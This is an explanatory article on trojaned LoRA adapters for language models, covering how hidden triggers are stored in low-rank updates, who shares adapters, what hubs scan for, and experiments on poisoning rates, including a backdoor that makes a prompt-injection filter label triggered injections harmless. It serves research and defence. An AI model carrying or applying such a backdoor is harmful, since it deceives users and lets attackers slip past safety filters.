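# Trojaned LoRA adapters and shareable plugin modules for language models

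## LoRA adapters, hidden triggers and who could be attacked

A LoRA adapter is a small file that changes how a large language model behaves without replacing the model. LoRA is short for low-rank adaptation, a training method from Microsoft that Hu, Shen and colleagues presented in *LoRA* (2021). Someone who has downloaded an open model (the base model) can add an adapter to make it better at answering medical questions, writing code or playing a fictional character. Anyone can publish an adapter on an adapter hub, a public site for sharing them. The best-known hub belongs to the company Hugging Face.

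A trojaned adapter has the skill its page advertises and a second behaviour that its maker hid in it. The hidden behaviour appears only when the input contains the trigger, which is a particular word, phrase or topic. Many researchers call such adapters "backdoored".

### What an adapter changes

A language model works by multiplying lists of numbers by large grids of numbers, called weight matrices, layer after layer. The numbers in these grids, called weights or parameters, hold what the model has learned. Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further on examples of one task, adjusting its weights so that it is more likely to give the answers the trainer wants.

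Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each task produces another model as big as the original. For GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that Hu and colleagues used as their running example, that means 350 GB per task. Training also takes much more memory than running the model, because the usual training algorithm keeps two running averages for every weight it adjusts.

LoRA leaves each original matrix $W_0$ as it is and learns a correction to it, the update $\Delta W$:

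$$h = W_0x + \Delta W x, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that enters the matrix and $h$ is the list that comes out. $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. $r$ is called the rank, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant that the trainer chooses. Training changes $A$ and $B$ but leaves $W_0$ frozen. $B$ starts as all zeros, so the adapted model is identical to the base model when training begins.

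$A$ first reduces the $k$ incoming numbers to $r$ numbers, and $B$ then maps those $r$ numbers to the $d$ outputs, so any change the adapter makes to this matrix is limited to what $r$ numbers can carry. Hu and colleagues guessed that learning a new task needs only a low-rank change, and on GPT-3 they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of 8. The matrix has 16,777,216 entries. The update stores 8 × 4,096 numbers in $A$ and the same number in $B$, for a total of 65,536, or 0.39% of the matrix's entries. The product $BA$ has the same dimensions as the full matrix, so the adapter can alter all 16.8 million weights, but not independently of one another.

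The same calculation gives a rough size for a whole adapter file. Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with attention matrices of this size. Correcting two matrices in each layer at rank 8 takes 64 × 65,536, or about 4.2 million, numbers, which take up 8.4 MB at two bytes each. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) puts an adapter for this model at about 10 MB, close to this estimate, and the model itself at 14 GB. A smaller model can have a bigger adapter. *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026), from the enterprise software company Red Hat, describes an adapter of about 35 MB for a model with half a billion parameters. That adapter corrects every attention and feed-forward matrix, and its 8.8 million numbers come to 1.75% of the model.

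The trainer chooses which parts of the model to adapt, called target modules, and these are usually attention and feed-forward matrices. In each layer, four attention projections (query, key, value and output) move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward matrices then process each position separately. Hu and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices. According to Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation page, the company's widely used adapter library, PEFT, targets the query and value projections by default and has a setting that covers all the linear layers.

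The page also says that a trainer can retrain another part of the model in full and save it with the adapter, or add newly trained vectors for individual tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). So a file with "LoRA" in its name may hold more than pairs of thin matrices, and anyone who inspects one needs to read its settings file as well.

### Merging an adapter or attaching it

A user can merge an adapter into the base model by computing $W = W_0 + \Delta W$ once for each matrix, then run the result like any other model. Alternatively, the user can attach the adapter at run time. The base weights then stay unchanged in memory, and the software computes $W_0x$ and $\Delta Wx$ separately and adds the results.

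A LoRA update gives the same output whether it is merged into the base weights or attached as a separate adapter, since $(W_0 + \Delta W)x = W_0x + \Delta Wx$. The choice is mostly about speed and convenience. Hu and colleagues point out that a merged model runs exactly as fast as a fully fine-tuned one, and that subtracting the update restores the base model. Attached adapters add a little time to each request, but they let a server keep one base model in memory and use a different adapter for each customer.

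The equality is mathematically exact but only approximate in practice, because a computer stores each weight with a limited number of digits. In *Model merging leads to different output*, a Hugging Face forum thread, a user compared the two modes on one example and found a root-mean-square difference of 0.0458 across an output of 4,096 numbers. The reply was that merging inevitably loses a little precision. The user had also loaded the original model in a 16-bit format and the adapted one in 32-bit, so some of the gap may come from that mismatch.

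Neither attaching an adapter nor merging it into the base model protects against a trojan by itself. A trojan that works when the adapter is attached will probably also work after merging, but merging makes the adapter harder to examine. PEFT's standard merging command drops the separate adapter from memory, so someone who receives only the merged model has a single set of weights in which the adapter's changes are no longer separate. Recovering those changes requires the original base model, whose weights can be subtracted from the merged ones.

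### What makes an adapter a trojan

The definition compares two models: the base model with the suspect adapter, and the same base model with an honest adapter for the same task (the "clean" model).

$$f_{\text{trojan}}(x)\;\begin{cases}\approx f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains no trigger}\\[2pt] = \text{the attacker's choice} & \text{if } x \text{ contains the trigger}\end{cases}$$

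Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) give nearly the same formula in *The Philosopher's Stone*. Liu and colleagues (2024) give a similar one with three cases, because they list a trigger added to an input separately from an input that is itself the trigger. The first line of the formula matters as much as the second, since an adapter that made the base model worse at its advertised task would find few users. Dong and colleagues want the trojaned adapter to do more than resemble honest ones. They want it to perform as well or better, because its reach depends on downloads.

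The trigger can be something added to an otherwise normal input, or it can be the whole input, such as a particular request that the attacker expects someone to make. It need not look odd. Liu and colleagues imagine a medical adapter that gives excellent answers but names a certain brand whenever a user mentions a particular symptom. A patient with that symptom would activate the trigger by asking a sensible question about it.

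No real adapter satisfies either line of the definition perfectly, so experimenters report rates. *Task performance* is the score on the advertised task when no trigger is present. *Attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the hidden behaviour. *False activation* is the share of inputs without a trigger that also produce it.

Suppose a trojaned adapter is built to make a model recommend one brand of medicine when a question contains a hidden trigger. A tester who knows the trigger asks the model 500 ordinary questions about medicines and 200 with the trigger, then asks the same questions with a clean adapter loaded instead. The counts below are invented.

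| Adapter | Questions | Asked | Answered correctly | Brand recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned | without trigger | 500 | 410 | 3 |
| Trojaned | with trigger | 200 | not scored | 186 |
| Honest | without trigger | 500 | 412 | 2 |
| Honest | with trigger | 200 | not scored | 3 |

The trojaned adapter's task performance is 410/500, or 82%. Its attack success rate is 186/200, or 93%, and its false activation rate is 3/500, or 0.6%. On the same three measures, the honest adapter scores 82.4%, 1.5% and 0.4%. It has no hidden behaviour, but the brand is sometimes a reasonable answer, so the last two rates are above zero. An attack success rate therefore means little without the same measurement on an honest adapter.

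At these rates, a user could not tell the trojaned adapter from the honest one in a casual trial. Over 100 ordinary questions, the chance of seeing the brand at least once is about 45% with the trojaned adapter and about 33% with the honest one.

Published attack success rates depend on what the experimenter counts. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, studied an adapter that labels messages to a chatbot as harmless or as prompt injections, meaning text that tries to take over the chatbot with its own instructions. The hidden behaviour was to label an injection harmless. Lelle measured attack success only on the 60 test messages that were injections, so each message changes the rate by 1.7 percentage points, and an adapter trained without a trojan scored 1.7%. Lelle also counted an unreadable answer as a success for the attacker, reasoning that a filter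 that returns nonsense has not flagged the injection.

When the hidden behaviour is a change in tone, there may be no share of successful attacks to report. In one of their 2024 experiments, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 grade how positive the answers on a chosen subject were, from 0 to 100, and reported how far the grade fell. A 40-point drop on that scale is not comparable with a 40% attack success rate.

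### Who attacks, and who is exposed

In the threat model, the list of assumptions about what each side can do, the user trusts the base model but gets the adapter from someone they do not know. The user has some reason to trust the base model, because it has a known publisher and anyone can check that a copy is unaltered by comparing its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file.

Lelle describes the rest in the most detail. The attacker makes the adapter, and so chooses the training data, controls the training, can test the result without time pressure and writes the description page. The attacker cannot change the base model, the user's software or the prompts that other people type. The user has the adapter's weights and the base model, knows the advertised task and can try any input. The user does not have the training data and does not know the trigger or what it would set off.

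OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance for software developers, warns in *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* that model cards, the description pages on model hubs, do not guarantee where a model came from. An attacker can take over a real supplier's account or create one that looks like it.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that people will download adapters from strangers even if they won't download complete models from them. The paper accepts a common objection to this line of research, that people don't need a stranger's model when Meta and others give good ones away, but only for complete models. It argues that trying a stranger's adapter is normal because adapters are quick to download, easy to swap, and offer things no established publisher supplies, such as a particular character for role-play. This is an argument from incentives, but it fits how people already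 use these sites. The attacker also needs little equipment, since Dong and colleagues assume only a consumer graphics card.

Somebody still has to supply the trigger, and often the victim will do it by accident. Dong and colleagues assume that the attacker never sees the user's input but knows what the adapter is for, and so can guess which requests or topics will come up. They add that an attacker might plant the trigger in documents the victim later gives the model to read, or recommend a trigger phrase on the adapter's description page.

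In Lelle's example, a developer installs the injection filter to protect an application, and any outsider who knows the trigger can then bypass it. This seems to conflict slightly with Lelle's own rule that the attacker cannot insert text into users' prompts. The two are consistent if the application accepts messages from the public, because the attacker can then send the trigger in their own message.

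The person harmed may be the one who downloaded the adapter, or a customer who uses an application built with it and has never heard of LoRA. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues worry most about people who run models on their own machines, because a company that hosts a chatbot can add safeguards after something goes wrong, while nobody monitors a local copy.

A hub that screens its uploads has a harder task than a single user. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) assumes a defender who has thousands of adapters to check, reads the weights and never runs the model.

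All of this describes what an attacker could do. Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face. On its recommendation, they searched the projects listed on a vulnerability-reporting platform and found no trojaned adapters. This is mildly reassuring at best, because a victim would have to notice a trojan before reporting it.

### Problems that resemble a trojan

Malicious code in a model file is a different attack from the trojans described here. Some file formats can carry program instructions along with the weights, and those instructions run on the user's computer when the file loads, whatever the user later types. This is ordinary malware, and scanners can look for it. A trojan consists of ordinary weights that are only used in matrix multiplications, so any harm comes through the text the model writes or the tools that text operates. A format that stores only numbers stops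 the malware but not the trojan. OWASP describes both risks, but one of its scenarios combines them in a compromised adapter that contains "hidden vulnerabilities and malicious code", which obscures a distinction that is important when choosing a defence.

An openly "uncensored" adapter is trained to stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and its page says so. It may well be dangerous, but it isn't a trojan, because it has no trigger, behaves the same way for everyone, and does what the user asked for. An adapter that advertises a different skill and stops the model from refusing only when a trigger appears is a trojan.

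A model can also become less safe without an attacker. In the 2024 paper, Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning may undo the original model's safety training. A well-meaning author who trains an adapter on customer-service transcripts could publish one that makes the base model refuse less often. Tests without a trigger can reveal this loss because it doesn't depend on a particular word or topic.

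## How adapters are shared and what is checked before they are loaded

Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, as Liu, Je and colleagues report in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026). The company scans uploaded files for malicious code and leaked passwords. The scans it lists don't test how a model behaves with the adapter attached, so whoever downloads the file has to test that themselves.

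### How many adapters there are

Almost all adapters shared for language models are LoRA adapters. *LoRATK* (Liu et al.) counted the adapters that Hugging Face listed for four popular base models on 8 May 2025 and read their configuration files to see which were LoRA.

| Base model | Shared adapters | LoRA adapters | LoRA share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-hf | 1,909 | 1,836 | 96.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 936 | 896 | 95.7% |
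| Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 850 | 783 | 92.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 848 | 796 | 93.9% |

The closest figure to a 2026 update covers only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last model in the table. When Liu, Je and colleagues collected adapters for their study, this model had more LoRA adapters than any other base model. They excluded adapters with no licence information, an unusual design or broken weights, which left 958. The May 2025 count was 796, but the newer figure also includes adapters for compressed copies of the model.

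Hugging Face reported in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) that it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, both nearly double the earlier figures. It also described a shift towards users making their own adapters and fine-tuned models. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) maps 63,000 Hugging Face models by ancestry. Most generative models on the map use adapters such as LoRA, whereas people who build classifiers almost always fine-tune the whole model.

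### From upload to use

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats adapter distribution as a separate type of attack because the attacker only has to upload a file, without controlling anyone else's training. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* covers two-factor authentication, which makes a publisher's account harder to steal, and signed commits, which let a downloader confirm that the holder of a particular key made the upload. Neither can show that the publisher is honest. Dong and colleagues want every model, dataset and adapter to carry an identity, so that people can trace and withdraw affected files once somebody finds a problem. This would limit the damage from a known trojan but wouldn't protect its first victim.

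The publisher also writes the description page, and readers can verify very little of it. The training data would be the most useful thing to have, because anyone could then train a clean adapter on it and compare the two. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked whether the training data for 311 LoRA adapters was public. They classed the data as fully public for only 35 adapters, or about 11%, and fully private for 221. The data for the other 55 was "semi-public", meaning that the publisher had modified a public dataset without releasing the code for the changes.

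Chen and colleagues combine the private and semi-public groups into one figure, 89% (276 of 311 adapters). Their introduction describes the 89% differently, as adapters whose makers released no data "or are trained directly on publicly available datasets". The quoted part looks like a mistake, since an adapter trained directly on public data belongs with the other 11%. The appendix with the counts doesn't explain how they chose the 311 adapters, so the percentage describes their sample and may not hold for the whole hub.

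Even full disclosure would not prove that an adapter was trained on clean data, because a publisher can name a clean dataset and train on a poisoned copy. Dong and colleagues suggest that hubs could vouch for adapters with proof-of-learning, a record of the training run that lets someone else verify how the weights were produced. Missing data also hinders attackers who want to trojan someone else's adapter. Chen and colleagues collected the figure on missing data for this reason, since their attack works without the original data.

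Next comes the configuration file, a short text file that names the base model, the rank and the target modules. Anyone can read it in a minute, and Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, show why people should. They searched the hub for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, took a random 40 from each set of results and applied two checks. The first was whether the configuration file named exactly the base model they had searched for. The second was whether the adapter changed the model by a meaningful amount, which they measured by adding up the squares of all its weight changes and taking the root:

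$$\text{total size} = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell} \lVert \Delta W_\ell \rVert_F^2}$$

Here $\ell$ runs over the adapted matrices, and an adapter needed a total above 1.0. Of the 80 adapters, 6 passed both checks and 18 didn't load. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 named a different base model and 11 had changes close to zero.

The 7.5% pass rate is less alarming than it sounds, because nearly all the Mistral failures were adapters made for a different version of the model. An adapter for version 0.2, for example, works well for someone who runs version 0.2. The rate estimates how often a careless user would find a working adapter through search, and is a poor measure of how many adapters work on the model their maker intended.

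A mismatched adapter can still do harm, because related models often have matrices of the same dimensions, so it loads without an error. When Aharon and colleagues merged four sound adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the result solved 61.5% of the 1,319 grade-school maths problems in a standard test. The score fell to 38.1% when they added a fifth adapter, made for the older Llama-3. Checking one line of the configuration file caught the mismatch, but a trial on ten short prompts did not, because the fifth adapter shifted the model's next-token probabilities by an amount within the range of the sound adapters.

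The quick trial exposed another adapter, which advertised coding ability but altered the weights so little that the model's top choice of next token never changed. Its presence on the hub suggests that publishers don't have to show that an adapter has its advertised skill. A trojaned adapter made for the right base model would pass both checks, and Aharon and colleagues say they did not design them to find backdoors.

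The user's main choice when downloading an adapter is the file format. Pickle, long the default for the PyTorch software library, can run code as the file loads. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page advises people to load pickle files only from publishers they trust, and the hub shows which program components a pickle file would import. The alternative, safetensors, stores only the weights. Liu, Je and colleagues accepted only safetensors files for their collection of 958 adapters, so users who refuse pickle files still have many adapters to choose from.

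Attaching an adapter takes very little work. In an example from *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), enabling LoRA through the PEFT library takes two extra commands. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang support adapted models, and several programs can also "hot-swap" adapters, exchanging one for another while the base model stays loaded. Liu and colleagues note in *LoRATK* that hot-swapping was added to vLLM because users asked for it.

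Apart from the publisher, the person who runs the model can check the most, for instance by comparing the model's answers with and without the adapter. They also have the least patience for testing, because hot-swapping is meant to let people try many adapters quickly, and few will spend hours on each one. Customers who use the finished application usually can't check anything, because they see neither the adapter nor its name.

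### What Hugging Face scans for

Hugging Face says it runs automated scans on every repository and every change for malware, dangerous pickle files and secrets. It also publishes results from outside security firms. Protect AI's scanner looks for exploits in several model formats, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page. JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds in a file and analyses it for malicious use, according to the *Hub documentation*.

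| Scanner | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| ClamAV | Known malware |
| picklescan | Malicious code in pickle files |
| TruffleHog | Passwords, access tokens and keys left in files |
| Protect AI's Guardian | Exploits in pickle, Keras and other model formats |
| JFrog's scanner | Malicious use of code found in a file |

TruffleHog mainly protects the uploader, who gets an email if a working password turns up in their files. The other scanners protect the downloader's computer. A trojaned adapter saved as safetensors would pass all five scanners, so a clean result means only that the file is probably safe to open.

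Recent changes have improved scanning for malicious code. Cisco, whose researchers maintain ClamAV, announced an update that covers threats specific to AI model files as well as ordinary malware. VirusTotal (2025), a service that analyses suspicious files, began collaborating with Hugging Face in October 2025 and has been adding support for tools that inspect model formats. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes better detection of attacks that work through other software libraries, though this is the vendor's account of its own product. In July 2026, the security menu of Hugging Face's documentation listed malware, pickle and secrets scanning, Protect AI and JFrog, but no behavioural test.

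Behaviour is much harder to test on this scale. According to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, the hub was gaining more than 100,000 models a month in early 2025, or about one every 26 seconds. Scanning a file doesn't require knowing its purpose, but to test an adapter's behaviour, the hub would have to load the right base model, work out what the adapter was supposed to do and then find the trigger by chance. Some researchers propose examining the adapter's weights instead.

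Hub scanning also misses adapters that people pass directly to each other, as members of semi-private communities may do. In *LoRATK*, Liu and colleagues describe such communities, often on the chat service Discord, where people use adapters to give a model a particular personality for role-play.

### Whether people download strangers' adapters

Liu and colleagues argue in *LoRATK* that people who would never run a stranger's complete model will still try a stranger's adapter, because no established publisher offers the same thing. They cite the number of adapters on offer, the demand for hot-swapping, the forums where people discuss role-play, and the 20,000 queries per second reportedly handled by character.ai, a commercial role-play service. All of this evidence is indirect. The character.ai figure shows that people enjoy role-play with language models, but they can do that on a company's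 website without downloading an adapter.

Download figures would be better evidence, but the available ones are too coarse to show how often people take adapters from strangers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) sorts Hugging Face downloads by how the maker derived the model. Supervised fine-tuning is the most common method, at 21%, and 7% of downloads go to models at least two steps removed from an original. People therefore download modified models in large numbers, but a maker can fine-tune with or without LoRA, and that maker may be a well-known company adapting its own model.

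There is a little evidence about who publishes the adapters that people use. Chen and colleagues wrote that individual developers make and share most of them. They chose six public adapters to attack, partly for their popularity, including a medical adviser, a tool that removes personal details from text and a generator of satirical Russian news. The first two came from the same personal account. Six adapters chosen partly for variety can't represent the hub, but they are consistent with the *LoRATK* description of where adapters come from.

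The argument also assumes that strangers' adapters are useful. Liu, Je and colleagues tested this with their 958 adapters on 62 tasks, most of which had right or wrong answers. For each task, they used 100 labelled examples to adjust how strongly each downloaded adapter acted on each part of the model. They then trained a new adapter from scratch on the same examples. The best downloaded adapters beat the base model by more than 5% in relative terms on several tasks, but few did meaningfully better than the new adapter.

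When researchers merged downloaded adapters with a newly trained one, choosing the downloaded adapters at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully, and adapters filled with random numbers gave similar results. The researchers suspect that the extra adapters helped mainly by keeping the new one from overfitting its few training examples, and that little of what the downloaded adapters had learned carried over.

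Aharon and colleagues came to a similar view from a much smaller sample. None of the four Llama adapters they audited improved the grade-school maths score by more than chance variation. The one built for maths gained one percentage point on 500 harder problems. That gain is smaller than the 1.6-point standard error they report for the base model on the same test, though they count it as a clear improvement.

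So the incentive argument is weak for a company with labelled data and someone who can train an adapter. It is stronger for a hobbyist who has neither, and for role-play, where no exam can measure an adapter's quality. People also have to download an adapter to find out that it disappoints. This gets an attacker some downloads, but someone who deletes the adapter after ten minutes probably won't encounter the trigger, so the attacker needs people to keep using it. But if most honest adapters are mediocre, an attacker who trains a decent one has little competition.

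### Reported incidents

Most reports of "backdoored" models on Hugging Face concern malware. In March 2024, The Hacker News reported that the security firm JFrog had found as many as 100 malicious models on the site. With some of them, loading a pickle file ran code that gave the attacker remote control of the user's computer. "Backdoor" here has its older meaning of a secret way into a machine, and the hub's scanners look for this kind of attack.

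Dong and colleagues found no trojaned adapters when they searched huntr, a platform that pays people for finding security flaws in AI software. The search dates from 2024, and victims may not report to huntr. Hugging Face notes that reports from huntr's members feed into Protect AI's scanner, which looks for exploits in model files, so someone whose medical chatbot keeps recommending the same brand would have no exploit of that kind to report.

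About 100 malicious files have been found but no trojaned adapters, partly because malicious files are easier to find. JFrog could find malware by scanning files, and malware that takes over a computer leaves traces such as unexpected network connections. A trojaned adapter leaves only text, or an action that the model took because of that text. The victim would have to notice that an answer was wrong, suspect the adapter rather than an ordinary model error, and then work out which part of the input had triggered it. Trojaned adapters may well be rare or absent on public hubs, since malware gives an attacker more control for less effort, but the lack of reports is weak evidence for that.

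## How a low-rank update stores a hidden trigger

The evidence on how trojaned adapters work internally comes from adapters that researchers trained themselves. Their experiments suggest that a trojan needs very little capacity or training data. Lelle built a reliable trojan with 23 altered training examples. In two studies of Llama models, most of the hidden behaviour depended on the adapter's feed-forward weights.

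### Reading a trigger and writing a response

The smallest possible update has rank 1. $A$ is then a single row of numbers, $a$, and $B$ is a single column, $b$. Leaving out the scaling constant, the update adds this to the output:

$$\Delta W x = b\,(a \cdot x)$$

To compute $a \cdot x$, the software multiplies each number in $a$ by the matching number in $x$ and sums the results. The sum measures how far the input $x$ points in the direction $a$. The update then multiplies $b$ by this sum and adds the result to the output. So $a$ determines which feature of the input the update responds to, and $b$ determines how the output changes. If $a$ matches the direction that a trigger word adds to the input, the update changes the output when that word appears.

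Here is an invented example. A layer receives three numbers and returns two scores, one for "harmless" and one for "injection", and the higher score becomes the label. The base matrix and the adapter are:

$$W_0 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad a = (0,\,1,\,1), \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the trigger word raises the second and third input numbers by 2 each.

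| Message | $x$ | Base scores | $a \cdot x$ | Final scores | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An injection | (3, 2, −2) | (3, 7) | 0 | (3, 7) | injection |
| The same injection with the trigger | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 7) | 4 | (7, 3) | harmless |
| Another injection, slightly similar to the trigger | (3, 2, −1) | (3, 6) | 1 | (4, 5) | injection |

The base model gives the first two messages identical scores because it adds the second number and subtracts the third, which cancels the trigger's effects. The adapter adds both numbers, so it detects the trigger and moves 4 points from "injection" to "harmless".

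In the last row, a partial match cuts the lead of "injection" from 3 points to 1 but doesn't change the label. An input of (3, 2, 0) would match more closely and cause a false activation, getting the label "harmless" with no trigger present.

A rank-1 adapter saves little storage on a matrix this small, since it stores five numbers and the full matrix has six. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it stores 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of the full matrix.

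An adapter's few parameters can be enough to store a trigger because the base model can already recognise the trigger and produce the attacker's chosen output. It learned in training to represent different words and topics as different directions, and it can already write an insult or answer "harmless", so the adapter only has to connect the trigger to that output.

In a real model, the attention layers also have to carry information about the trigger word forward, because it is usually some distance from where the answer begins. The base model's attention already does this, even if the adapter doesn't change it. The model also needs a threshold, because a rank-1 update responds a little to every partial match. The non-linear step inside each feed-forward block can provide one, as can the final choice of the next word.

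This account explains why a trojan can fit in a small adapter, but trojans in real adapters are less concentrated. Lelle's main adapters had rank 16 and changed 196 matrices, so each had 3,136 pairs of reading and writing directions. If the trojan used only one or two of those pairs, a few directions should have stood out in the weights. Lelle looked for that pattern while building a weight detector and found that it barely distinguished trojaned adapters from clean ones. The trojaned adapters instead had slightly larger changes spread over many matrices.

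### How much poisoned data it took

Lelle's experiments used Qwen 2.5 1.5B, an open model from Alibaba with 1.5 billion parameters, and the adapter that labels messages as harmless or as prompt injections. The clean training set had 546 messages. Lelle added copies of some injections with the trigger in front and the false label "harmless". All the clean messages stayed in the set, so every adapter learned the real task from the same examples.

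| Poisoned examples | Relative to clean examples | Attack success | Standard deviation | Accuracy without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.7% | one run | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 1.7% | one run | 96.6% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31.1% | 8.6 points | 94.5% |
| 19 | 3.5% | 56.1% | 5.5 points | 95.4% |
| 22 | 4.0% | 68.9% | 21.7 points | 96.8% |
| 23 | 4.2% | 91.7% | 2.4 points | 95.7% |
| 25 | 4.6% | 100% | one run | 95.7% |

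Rows that include a standard deviation show averages over three training runs. Lelle counts an attack as reliable once it succeeds more than 90% of the time with little variation between runs, which happened at 23 examples. The paper's list of contributions gives 4.2% as 25 examples, but 4.2% of 546 is 23.

Accuracy without the trigger barely changed. The test set has only 116 messages, so each one accounts for 0.9 percentage points, and the values in the last column differ by at most two or three messages. Someone running the standard test would have no reason to prefer the clean adapter.

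In Lelle's runs, attack success rose gradually but noisily with the number of examples. The first set of runs tested nothing between 10 examples, where attack success was 1.7%, and 25, where it was 100%, which made the rise look like a sharp threshold. A finer set showed the slope between them, though average success was lower at 22 examples (68.9%) than at 21 (78.9%). With 22 examples, some runs produced a strong trojan and others a weak one.

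Lelle attributes this variation to which injections the attacker happens to poison. That may be right, but the experiment can't show it, because a single random seed (a number that fixes the computer's random choices) controlled three things in each run: the selection of poisoned examples, the adapter's starting weights and the order of the training data. Any of these could have caused the variation. Separating their effects would require varying one while holding the other two constant.

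A larger model needed less poisoned data. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, 15 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 96.1%, compared with 31.1% on the smaller model. Five examples averaged 25.6%, but the three runs ranged from 3.3% to 58.3%, and the paper's summary reports only the highest. If the read-and-write account is right, a larger model may have clearer features to read, though nobody has tested this explanation here.

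The results with Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, were less consistent. With 25 poisoned examples, one of three adapters reached only 27–30%. Another scored 90% in one evaluation and 72% in a second. Lelle attributes such gaps to one to three test messages, but 18 points would be 11 of the 60 injections in the full test. The attack clearly works on Llama, but the 4.2% threshold comes from one Qwen model and one dataset.

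### The effect of rank

Lelle also trained adapters of rank 8 and rank 32 on the smaller Qwen model, with 25 poisoned examples and three runs at each rank. The trigger worked 52.8% of the time on average at rank 8 and every time at rank 32. The rank-16 result of 100% comes from a single run, so the comparison between ranks 8 and 32 is more reliable. Accuracy on the real task was similar at all three ranks, between 95.4% and 96.3%.

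This is consistent with the rank-1 example, which only shows that one direction *can* be enough to hold a trigger. Training has to find such an update in a limited number of steps while also learning the main task, and more directions may make that easier. Lelle also kept the scaling constant $\alpha$ fixed, so each doubling of the rank halved the multiplier $\alpha/r$, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.

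A low rank is a poor safeguard. At rank 8, an attacker could still get an injection past the filter about half the time, and could add more poisoned examples. The attacker also chooses the rank. A hub that refused high-rank adapters would turn away honest publishers too, and Lelle measured the benefit of a low rank at only one level of poisoning.

### What the adapter recognised as the trigger

The trigger in the main experiments was a reference to a numbered section of an RFC, one of the documents that define internet standards, and every poisoned example used the same reference. Lelle expected the adapter to learn the general pattern of a technical authority followed by a section number, reasoning that a low-rank update could store a pattern more compactly than an exact phrase. To test this, Lelle put 42 phrases in front of the test injections and counted how often each phrase got an injection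 labelled harmless. Each column below describes one adapter.

| Phrase before the injection | 15 poisoned examples | 20 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC references with a section number | 16% | 26% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC references without a section number | 11% | 20% | 81% | 90% |
| ISO, NIST and similar references with a section number | 8% | 4% | 20% | 17% |
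| A section number alone | 4% | 0% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

With 50 poisoned examples, almost any RFC reference activated the trojan, including references absent from the training data. References to ISO or NIST standards rarely did, even when they had the same form. The section number made little difference. Training had apparently tied the hidden behaviour to the term "RFC", and Lelle calls this token-level generalization.

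The boundary isn't sharp. An average of 17% is well above the rate for random phrases, and in a separate test one ISO reference activated the trojan 35–38% of the time on the strongly poisoned adapters. With less poisoning, the trojan was also more closely tied to the exact phrase. At 20 examples, other RFC references worked about half as often as the trigger. Lelle suggests that training first memorises the phrase and later settles on the single term, but the table compares finished adapters rather than following one through training.

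An attacker therefore doesn't need to repeat the original trigger, and a network engineer could activate the trojan by mentioning an RFC for ordinary reasons. A defender who tests several technical citations is most likely to catch the trojan if one of them is an RFC. Lelle's behavioural detector, which had no RFC among its test phrases, still caught every adapter with 20 or more poisoned examples but missed some with 15 to 19.

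Trained on the same poisoned examples, Llama 3.2 1B learned something different. Other RFC references were weaker triggers on this model than references to ISO and similar bodies. In the two strongest adapters, the hidden behaviour was tied to the first word of the trigger phrase, which was an ordinary word. Of the 41 phrases in this test, the 16 that began with the same letters as that word triggered the behaviour 84–90% of the time on average, and the other 25 triggered it 6–10% of the time. One of the 16 was a meaningless string of rare words that began with the same token, and it worked as well as a sensible citation. The one phrase with the opening word in capitals almost never worked.

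Lelle then tested the smaller Qwen model with a second trigger, which was about twice as long and made up mostly of common words. The average success rate fell to 79.4%, and the trojan didn't seem to depend on any single word. In one adapter, the exact phrase worked 82% of the time, versions with one word or code replaced worked 78% of the time, and a version in capitals worked 42% of the time. No type of unrelated phrase worked more than 3% of the time. Lelle guesses that an adapter attaches a trojan to a rare word if the trigger has one and to a longer stretch of text if it doesn't. That is hard to accept as a general rule, because the Llama adapters attached the trojan to a common word even though a rare term was available.

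The read-and-write account is consistent with all of these outcomes. Every poisoned example contained the same phrase, so the opening word, the term "RFC" and the whole citation predicted the false label equally well. Training could use whichever feature was easiest to read in that base model. If the attacker had used many kinds of citation, the adapter might well have learned the general pattern that Lelle first expected, but this was not tested in any of these experiments.

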